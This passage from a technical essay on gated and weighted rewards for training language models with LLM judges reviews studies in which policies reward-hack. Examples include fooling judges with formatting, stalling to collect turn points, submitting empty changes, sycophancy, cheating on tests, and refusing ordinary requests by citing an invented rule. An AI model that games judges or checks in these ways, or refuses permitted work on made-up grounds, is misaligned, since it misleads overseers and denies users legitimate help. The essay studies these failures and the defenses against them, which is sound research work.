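The estimate is much more precise when averaged over a whole training step. A step with 8,192 reports and a 30% pass rate has 5,734 failures, and judging 5% of them takes about 287 calls. At $0.002 each, those calls cost $0.57 and reduce the gate's saving from 70% to 66.5%. If the judge's scores for failures average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the weighted estimate of that average has a standard error of 0.027.

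A plain average of the 287 sampled scores would be better still, with an error of 0.015. The weights are necessary when the sampling rate varies. For example, a developer might judge 20% of failed lookups and 1% of parser failures, because failed lookups are more likely to be good reports. Without weights, the failed lookups would then dominate the average.

Predicting the judge's scores can reduce the variance further. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a method of this kind for human audits of the grades that language models give to AI agents. For failed reports, the developer would start with a predicted score m for every failure, perhaps from a small model, and add (J − m)/ε for those that the judge grades. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the developer fixes the sampling rates in advance and predicts each report's score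 without using the judge's score for that report. The variance for one report becomes (J − m)² × (1 − ε)/ε. If the prediction for the report above is off by 0.1, the variance is 36 times smaller than before.

The method fails if some reports have no chance of selection. Moya and colleagues, who use similar weights to correct training, require every audit probability to be above zero. An ordinary gate sets the probability to zero for every report that fails it, and no later weighting can correct for that.

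### Why the weighted scores should stay out of the reward

Also adding the weighted scores to the reward would defeat the purpose of a correctness gate, because failed candidates would get back, on average, what the gate takes away. For a gate that exists only to save money, it would restore the expected reward of full judging at a fraction of the cost, but GRPO handles rare, very large rewards badly.

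Suppose three reports in a group of eight pass and get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The judge would give each of the five failures 0.6, but the random draw selects only one, which gets 0.6/0.05 = 12. The table compares the advantages.

| Report | No failures judged | One failure judged and weighted | All failures judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, 0.9 | 1.80 | −0.22 | 2.36 |
| Passes, 0.7 | 1.24 | −0.27 | 0.56 |
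| Passes, 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.24 |
| Fails, selected | −0.74 | 2.64 | −0.34 |
| Fails, not selected | −0.74 | −0.45 | −0.34 |

The selected failure gets nearly all the reinforcement, and training discourages the best report in the group. Most groups would contain no selected failure, but the errors do not cancel, because the standard deviation changes with the draw.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that as one reward in a group becomes extreme, its advantage approaches a fixed limit and all the other advantages approach a single value of the opposite sign. They also measured the effect in training. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs, a weak test that could wrongly accept them served as the gate, and a stronger test checked a random 28% of those that passed. The penalty for a caught cheat was multiplied by 1/0.28. When advantages were divided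 by the standard deviation, 19% of outputs were still cheats at the end of training, compared with less than 1% without that division.

Removing the division removed the bias, but the policy still scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than one trained with a fixed penalty and about the same number of checks. Checking every passing candidate gave about the same accuracy as the fixed penalty, so noise from the random weighting probably caused the lower scores. In a staged reward, the sampled scores are safer to use for monitoring.

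### Logging every stage

A gate already produces a verdict at each stage, so recording the verdicts takes almost no extra work. The overall pass rate is not enough, because opposite changes at different stages can cancel out. If the share of reports that parse rises from 60% to 90% while the share of parsed reports that cite only real sources falls from 75% to 50%, the overall rate stays at 45%. The average reward can also stay the same while the pass rate and judge scores change. It is 0.54 when 90% of reports pass with an average judge score of 0.60, and also when 75% pass with an average score of 0.72.

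A useful log records each stage's pass rate among the candidates that reached it, the judge's average score for those that passed, and the reason for each failure. It should also count candidates without a verdict separately.

Tam and colleagues suggest an alert when more than 10% of candidates fail the structural check. In their run it would have gone off at step 6, when the total reward had already dropped by almost half a point. The alert would have given little warning, but it would have pointed to the cause, since the total reward can drop either because the tools got worse or because they stopped passing the check. It would also have gone off at steps 1 and 2, when failures are normal.

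A 5% limit on the failure rate would have caught the rise to 9.4% at step 4. That rise was probably not chance, since with about 200 tools per step, random variation would account for only 1 or 2 points. But the total reward still went up at step 4, and the failure rate fell back on its own at step 5. Such an alert is a reason to read some of the failures, but stopping the run because of it alone would be premature.

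### Passing candidates that fool the judge

A candidate can pass every check and still get a high score it doesn't deserve, and a log of pass rates won't show this. A gate helps only if it tests for the candidate's fault.

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found such a case by accident while comparing 16 training runs. In one run, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. After about 400 steps, the accuracy measured by the judge jumped from about 30% to about 95%. It also jumped on questions that the model had never trained on, which the same judge graded.

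The policy had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and sections of invented context, rather than to answer correctly. In a separate sample of 150 HotpotQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 50.7% of the responses, but only 16.0% contained the correct answer or its main words. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy is so much lower in this sample than on the training curve.

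Grading the same answers five times gave almost identical results, so averaging several grades would not have helped. The bias also existed before training. When GPT-4o added headings and bullet points to the original model's answers to the unseen questions, the share that the judge accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, although corrections that GPT-4o made while reformatting could explain part of the increase.

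A format gate would have passed these tidy responses. A gate that required the correct answer to appear in the text would have rejected about three quarters of the responses the judge accepted. Su instead gave the judge a much shorter prompt and has not seen the problem since. But it had appeared in only one of the 16 runs, so several clean runs could be luck.

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to search for. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a rubric judge. In one run, the policy learned first from example answers and then from the judge's scores. It increasingly wrote that its response was complete and correct instead of giving the derivation the question asked for. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the responses for such claims. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it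 to quote supporting text and give no credit for these claims alone. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The judge could therefore recognize most of the empty claims once its prompt mentioned them. By then, all eight responses had full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so in those groups the rubric no longer separated good responses from bad ones. The habit may have come from the examples, since the model that wrote them was told to maximize the rubric score. In another run without that instruction, the policy drifted toward writing outlines of what an answer should contain, and the judge rewarded those too.

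### Stronger judges and more rules

A better judge may only change how the policy exploits it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train policies. Some small judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The large judge graded the finished policies.

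Policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly perfect scores in training, while their scores from the large judge fell. A bigger training judge delayed this but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored higher with the large judge too, but the most successful one did so by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs, and all of them followed this strategy.

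The large judge kept accepting these outputs after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn about them. The policy also won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. One trick can work on several judges, so their agreement is weak evidence that an output is good.

Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict any of this. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9 and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large judge, yet the policies trained with them behaved very differently. The problem would not have appeared in a short training run either, because the scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

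Adding a rule for each trick as it appears has limited value too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in a model's fine-tuning data and then trained it against several judges. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure, which is

exposure = candidates per step × share of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

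With 256 candidates per step, a kind of candidate that makes up 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

A gate multiplies the exposure by the share of these answers that it lets through. A rule that catches one kind therefore reduces the exposure from that kind to zero but doesn't change the exposure from the others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, and in every run the policy exploited another kind instead. When the rule blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first in the original run, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

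The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. A worthless answer that the judge wrongly rewarded had about 2.6 times the advantage there that it had on easy problems, because few other answers in its group received any reward. A strict gate creates the same conditions for any worthless answer that passes it, because the gate rejects most of the others.

### Checking what passes

The remaining defense is to send some passing candidates to a more reliable check. The choice of candidates matters because a cheat's advantage depends on how many candidates in its group pass. Under GRPO, if k of the eight candidates in a group pass and all get the same reward, each has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). A cheat therefore has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only candidate to pass, but 0.58 if it is one of six. For this reason, Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those in which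 the fewest candidates passed.

The experiment used Wong and colleagues' programming problems, whose tests have a loophole. It started from a 4-billion-parameter policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. Each run could check a third of the passing programs.

| Passing programs checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single programs at random | 46–56% |
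| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | close to 0% |

The last method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because its budget was a share of the passing programs and fewer programs passed once the cheating stopped. It failed when that budget was a tenth of the passing programs instead of a third.

The penalty for cheating mattered as much as the choice of which groups to check. A pass earned 3.5 points, an honest failure 0.5, and a caught cheat −2.5. In other runs, a caught cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If every passing program in a group is a caught cheat, this makes all the rewards equal, and the update does nothing to discourage cheating. In those runs, checking the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%.

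Other ways of choosing what to check can require more checks as the policy changes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), audits that targeted disagreements between two scorers grew from a planned 5% of candidates to 8.2%, because training widened the disagreements. Random audits stayed at a fixed rate during training, and the policy's results were better when that rate was higher.

The experiments by Li and colleagues also had a strong check that was reliable and easy to run, but research reports have no such check. The best one available is probably a careful human reader, who can read only a few reports per step. The reader should start with any report that was the only one in its group to pass, since training reinforces those most strongly, whatever the judge's score.

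## Experiments that compare gated, softly gated and ungated rewards

A researcher can measure a gate's effect by training the same policy with and without it. The experiments below make this comparison, or a similar one, for gates that test whether an output succeeds, how good it is or whether it cheats. These gates are meant to prevent reward hacking or to give one goal priority over another, and none of the experiments reports a reduction in judge calls.

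### Points for every turn

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories. The model has up to 15 turns per attempt. In each turn it can run a shell command, edit a file, search the web or submit its work. The main reward depends on how the attempt ends.

| End of the attempt | Main reward |
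|---|---|
| The policy never submits | −2 |
| It submits without having changed anything | −1 |
| It submits a change that fails the tests | 0 |
| It submits a change that passes the tests | 10 |

This policy almost never earned the reward of 10, so Sun and colleagues added small rewards for each turn. A turn earns 0.1 for the required format, 0.1 if the command runs without an error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit tool (0.1 for a web search). Rules determine all of these rewards, without a judge. One version adds all the rewards together. In the gated version, the rewards for turns count only if the policy submits a real change.

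Under the ungated sum, a policy can score higher by never submitting than by submitting a failed repair. A turn can earn 0.4, so a policy that runs 15 harmless commands and never submits collects 6 points, loses 2 and ends with 4. A policy that submits a failed repair after five turns gets only 2. With the gate, the first policy gets −2 and the second still gets 2.

With the summed reward, the policy learned to stall by repeating a text-search command until its turns ran out. Its total reward rose while the main reward fell. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds.

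| Training | Attempts that submit | Attempts that submit a real change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Sum, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gate, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the policy learned something not very useful instead. The share of empty submissions, in which the policy submitted without changing anything, is the first column of percentages minus the second. It rose from 28% before training to 71% after 75 steps, so nearly all the additional submissions were empty. An empty submission earns −1 instead of −2, and the gate doesn't affect that difference. By step 100, the policy submitted real changes less often than before training.

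The results were better on the other benchmark, 50 tasks about crashes in the Linux kernel. After 75 steps with the gate, real changes had risen from 12% to 42% of attempts, although empty submissions had also risen, from 10% to 44%. The policy solved none of these tasks, and the 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified is one task in 500. The experiment therefore shows that the gate stopped one kind of reward hacking, but not that it made the policy better at programming.

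Sun and colleagues also tested four settings for the gate's threshold: the points for turns counted always, only after a submission of any kind, only after a real change, or only after a successful repair. (Read literally, the paper's formula would also deny these points to failed repairs at the third setting, but its description of the settings contradicts this.) When the points always counted, submissions and real changes both dropped to zero after 75 steps. When they counted only after a successful repair, both measures improved, but more slowly than when any submission was enough. Sun and colleagues conclude that the points for turns can help.

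With the strictest threshold, the gate was almost always shut, so that run shows roughly what the model learns from the main reward alone. The model could learn something from it because the main reward has three different values for failure.

### A gate that stays shut

Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that a gate that almost never opens is more harmful when every failure gets the same reward. The warning concerns a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its main reward is the overlap between its answer and the correct one. Extra terms reward answers that the retrieved text supports, and penalise frequent searches, repeated searches and malformed calls.

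The gate multiplies these extras by a number that rises with correctness. If nearly every answer scores 0, the extras rarely count and the policy gets little signal from any part of the reward. For such tasks, Verma recommends fine-tuning on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions before adding the gate.

A gate of this form also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer gets 0 whether it follows one search or twenty repeated searches. The reward therefore does not discourage wasteful searching on questions the policy cannot answer, which are probably the ones where it searches most. To discourage wasteful searching on every question, a developer would have to leave those penalties outside the gate.

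The first evidence for this gate comes from a run without it. The share of held-out questions that the policy answered exactly right fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training score had climbed to about 0.50. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the policy collapsed again. Later runs changed one part of the gated reward at a time, but their results are available only as short descriptions.

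| Reward | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correctness without the extras | Collapsed into repeated searching, stopped at about step 600 |
| Extras added without a gate | Kept training, but got worse |
| Extras with a fixed multiplier | The worst of these runs |

The original ungated run collapsed but the one in this table did not, so the missing gate cannot have been the only cause of the collapse. Verma similarly concludes that gating improves training but is not what prevents collapse.

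The result for the fixed multiplier is harder to interpret. If the multiplier ignored correctness, the reward was again a weighted sum and differed from the ungated one only in its weights, yet it did worse. Either the weights matter a great deal or chance affected the ranking. The book's figures for its best gated policy also differ, averaging about 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, both on 500 questions per dataset. That gap is larger than the decline from 26.8% to 19.9% that led Verma to add the gate.

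### Two problems out of 46

In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate on mathematical proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 problems and tested it on 46 others. Only the training prompts included solutions to easier parts of each problem. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked whether a proof was correct and graded its reasoning with a whole number p from 1 to 5. It did both in a single call, so the gate could not reduce the amount of judging.

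With the hard gate, a wrong proof gets 0 and a correct one gets

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

The soft gate lets a wrong proof earn something for its reasoning, and the ungated version is a plain weighted sum.

| Gate | Proofs judged correct | Number out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 |
| None | 39.13% | 18 |

The hard gate leads the soft gate by two problems and no gate by three. Its figure is an average over three seeds, but Tu and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used for the other two figures. When they trained the same model without the added solutions, the best and worst seeds were five problems apart. For a different comparison on the same 46 problems, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 percentage points. With a similar margin here, the soft gate could still be better, despite the hard gate's two-problem (4.35-point)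 lead.

The hard gate also benefited from well-chosen constants. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of values for the two constants, 0.6 and 4, and kept the best, which scored 45.65%. The other eight scored between 39.37% and 42.75%, averaging 41.6%. With ordinary constants, the hard gate therefore did about as well as the soft gate.

The groups in this experiment had only two proofs, which limits what the gate could change. Under GRPO, the better of two proofs gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. The judge is instructed to give a wrong proof at most 3 for reasoning, so in an ungated sum with the same weights a wrong proof gets at most 0.3. A correct proof gets at least 0.7, so it receives the higher reward with or without the gate. If both proofs are correct, the gated and ungated rewards are identical.

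The hard gate and the sum therefore lead to different updates only when both proofs are wrong. The gate then gives no signal, while the sum reinforces whichever wrong proof has the higher grade for reasoning. So the experiment tests whether a policy should learn from a judge's preference between two wrong proofs. The gate did better by three problems, which is evidence against learning from that preference. HERO had the opposite result, since ranking the answers that a rule had rejected improved its policy.

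Tu and colleagues also report what share of wrong proofs got at least 3 for reasoning: 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. The 0% probably refers to wrong proofs that earned a reward for their reasoning, which is zero by definition under a hard gate. It cannot describe the judge's grades, because the average grade over all test proofs in that run was 3.89. About 54% of those proofs were wrong and could get no more than 3, so even if every correct proof got a 5, nearly every wrong one must have got a 3.

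### A product and an average

Shu and colleagues' SAIL-RL reward multiplies three scores, for the decision to reason, the reasoning and the answer. They also trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the average of the three scores. In separate tests, they used a reward for correct answers only and a judge that gave graded scores. MathVision and LogicVista test visual reasoning, and MMMU consists of college-level questions with images.

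| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 47.3 | 61.4 | not reported |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product, yes-or-no verdicts | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Product, graded scores | 47.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |

On both benchmarks that allow the comparison, the policy did worse with the average than with correctness alone. Including a language model's score for the reasoning thus gave worse results than leaving it out, unless the reward multiplied that score by correctness. The differences are only about one point, though, and Shu and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

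The average was also a weak baseline because it gives the answer only a third of the weight. A wrong answer with a sensible decision and approved reasoning scores 0.67, twice as much as a right answer that fails on the other two counts. A sum with most of its weight on the answer might have done much better, but Shu and colleagues tested only equal weights.

The bottom row of the table shows the results with a softer gate. The judge could score each aspect of the reasoning anywhere between 0 and 1, which made the product softer, and the policy's results fell by 2 to 4 points. On LogicVista and MMMU, they were then lower than with the average of yes-or-no verdicts. Shu and colleagues think a judge cannot reliably distinguish reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, so the finer scale mostly adds noise. In this experiment, the judge's scale mattered about as much as the choice between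 multiplying and adding.

### Multiplying instead of setting a threshold

Graded scores did better in a study of response length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted to stop policies from writing ever longer responses without making the responses worse. Their method, GR3, multiplies the task reward R by a factor that falls as the response gets longer:

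S = 1 / (1 + α × ℓ/m)

Here ℓ is the response's length and m is the average length in its group. With α set to 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

Li, Lou and colleagues found that adding a brevity term to the reward failed at every weight they tried, because the policy could raise its reward by shortening its responses regardless of their quality. A common remedy is to gate the length penalty so that it applies only to correct answers. If S is the brevity score and the penalty is 1 − S, a correct answer gets 1 − (1 − S) = S and a wrong one gets 0. Multiplying the task reward by S gives the same two values. They prove that the gate and the product are therefore equivalent when the task reward is 0 or 1.

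The two designs differ when the task reward is graded, as it is when a reward model scores chat responses, because the gate then needs a threshold. Suppose the penalty, 1 − S, applies only when R is above 0.6, and that S is 0.75. A response with R = 0.59 keeps its 0.59, while a slightly better one with R = 0.61 loses 0.25 and gets 0.36. The second response would need an R above 0.84 to get a higher reward than the first. The product gives them 0.44 and 0.46, so the better response gets the higher reward.

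When Li, Lou and colleagues trained on chat prompts, every threshold they tried led to a lower task reward than plain GRPO and to shorter responses than the original model's. With the product, the task reward kept up with plain GRPO and the responses stayed at a reasonable length. The paper shows these results only as curves. In the main chat experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the product had a 92.8% win rate on Arena-Hard and averaged 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 90.6% and 2,343 tokens after plain GRPO.

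Li, Lou and colleagues blame the jump in reward at the threshold, but the jump may have been tiny. For chat, they set α to 0.00133, which makes the penalty for a response of average length about 0.001. If the threshold runs used the same α, the jump could matter only in groups whose quality scores were almost equal, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it.

The direction of the jump also matters. This gate switches on a penalty, so a response loses reward when it crosses the threshold. In the running example, a report that passes the gate gains the judge's score, so passing never lowers its reward. A brevity bonus that counts only above a certain quality score also makes the reward jump upward. The experiment is therefore good evidence against applying a penalty above a threshold, but much weaker evidence against hard gates that add a reward.

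A correctness gate does not make every length penalty safe either. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a gated penalty from earlier work, based on how many standard deviations a correct answer's length was from the average. On MATH500, where most problems are easy for these models, the policy scored 76.0% with a light penalty and 60.5% with a heavier one, while plain GRPO reached 87.2% and the product 88.7%. When all the correct answers to an easy problem have nearly the same length, the standard deviation is small, and a few extra tokens reduce the reward sharply. In one example, the policy cut its reasoning to a single incoherent line and got the answer wrong. The gate gave wrong answers no reward for brevity, but the policy still shortened correct answers until they became wrong.

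### Making a soft gate stricter

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, varied the strength of a gate instead of switching it on or off. Their gate is a small classifier, the auditor, which reads the internal activations of a reward model and estimates the probability A that a response earned its score honestly. To train the auditor, they had a second language model search for responses that the reward model overrates. If R is the reward model's score, the policy receives

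R × A^γ

When γ is 0, there is no gate. As γ grows, the gate becomes stricter and eventually passes only responses that the auditor is almost certain are genuine. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. The table shows how much of its reward a response keeps at each of these two values.

| γ | A = 0.89 | A = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
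| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% |
| 10 | 31% | 0% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 removes almost all of the exploitative response's reward and about a fifth of the genuine one's. Raising it further lowers mainly the genuine response's reward. The training results followed this pattern. Beigi and colleagues report that the best γ was 2 in two of their three tasks and 3 in the other. Above these values, reward hacking continued to decline, but the gate also suppressed good behaviour and the responses became less useful. They report this result, too, only as curves.

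The gate was very effective at the best settings. The table compares it with ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score in the sycophancy task | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt | 37.1% | 38.4% |
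| Average length in the summarising task | 341 tokens | 157 tokens |

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the overrated responses they had collected and used it without a gate. Sycophancy fell only to 43.1% and cheating only to 32.3%, so the gate had an effect beyond that of the extra data.

Even a well-adjusted gate changed the ranking of good responses. Among genuine high-scoring responses, the rank correlation between the rewards before and after gating was between 0.58 and 0.75, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. For example, a response with a score of 0.88 and an A of 0.95 gets 0.79 when γ is 2. A better response, with a score of 0.95, gets only 0.69 because the auditor is slightly less sure about it and gives it an A of 0.85. The mistakes of a soft gate thus affect many responses, while those of a hard gate fall on the few it wrongly rejects.

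This gate cannot save any scoring, because the reward model has to score every response to produce the activations that the auditor needs.

### How far the evidence goes

Every comparison between a gate and a sum favoured the gate. Two experiments from earlier sections also support gating. Policies answered more accurately when a length reward counted only for correct answers, and SpecRL's specifications passed verification less often after the researchers removed the verification stage. Because the tasks and methods differ so much, this agreement is stronger evidence than any single result. It seems well established that a policy will neglect a difficult goal when it can earn easy points without meeting it.

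The size of the benefit is much less certain. Nearly all the researchers were testing their own methods and gave the alternatives less attention. SAIL-RL, for example, tested the summed reward with only one set of weights. Researchers would also be less likely to publish a gate that made no difference. The policies in the six comparisons above had at most 8 billion parameters. Mehta and colleagues trained a far larger model with a gate, but had no ungated run for comparison.

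Most of the reported gaps between rewards are only a few percentage points, which small tests cannot resolve. If two policies each solve about 45% of problems, estimating the difference between them to within 4 points takes roughly 1,200 test problems. That figure accounts only for chance in the choice of problems. Results can also vary between training runs with the same reward, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

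The experiments do not settle whether hard gates are better than soft ones. Tu and colleagues found a small advantage for a hard gate, Li, Lou and colleagues found that a smooth factor beat every threshold, and Beigi and colleagues found the best results in between. The kind of check may explain much of the disagreement. Softening a gate has no benefit if the check gives a reliable yes or no. But if the check gives an uncertain estimate, a hard threshold can pass one output and reject another that is nearly identical, so a factor that changes gradually does less damage.

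A more basic difficulty in applying these results to a gate that saves judge calls is that most of the experiments withhold an easy reward until the policy reaches a hard goal. The policy gets points for running commands only if it submits a change, or for tidy reasoning only if the proof is correct. A gate that saves judge calls usually withholds a hard reward, the judge's score for quality, until the policy meets an easy requirement such as correct formatting.

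Removing the first kind of gate lets the model take a shortcut, but removing the second kind usually doesn't, because a badly formatted report still needs a high score from the judge. The exception is a gate that checks for a fault the judge tends to miss, such as an invented source. There is therefore little reason to expect a plain format check to produce the improvements that these experiments found, and false rejections and excessive caution remain problems.

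No published experiment seems to have compared a policy trained behind a cheap check with one trained with the judge scoring every candidate. Tam and colleagues' tool-writing system used a structural check as a gate, which saved many judge calls, but they did not train a version without it. The nearest evidence comes from HERO, where the gate tested correctness. The policy did worse when the reward model ranked only the accepted answers, as it would behind a gate that saves calls, than when it ranked the rejected answers too. Skipping the scorer on failures can therefore produce a worse policy, at least when the failures differ in ways the policy can learn from.

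The missing experiment would not be expensive. It would compare three rewards: the judge's score alone, the judge's score behind the gate, and the judge's score with a small deduction for failing the check. A different judge, or human readers, should grade the trained policies. The researcher can run the training judge on every candidate in all three cases, because discarding a score has the same effect on the policy as never computing it. The discarded scores would also show how good the rejected candidates were. A run of 100 steps with 512 candidates per step takes 51,200 judge calls, or about $100 at the running example's price of $0.002 per call. With three seeds for each reward, the judging would cost about $920.
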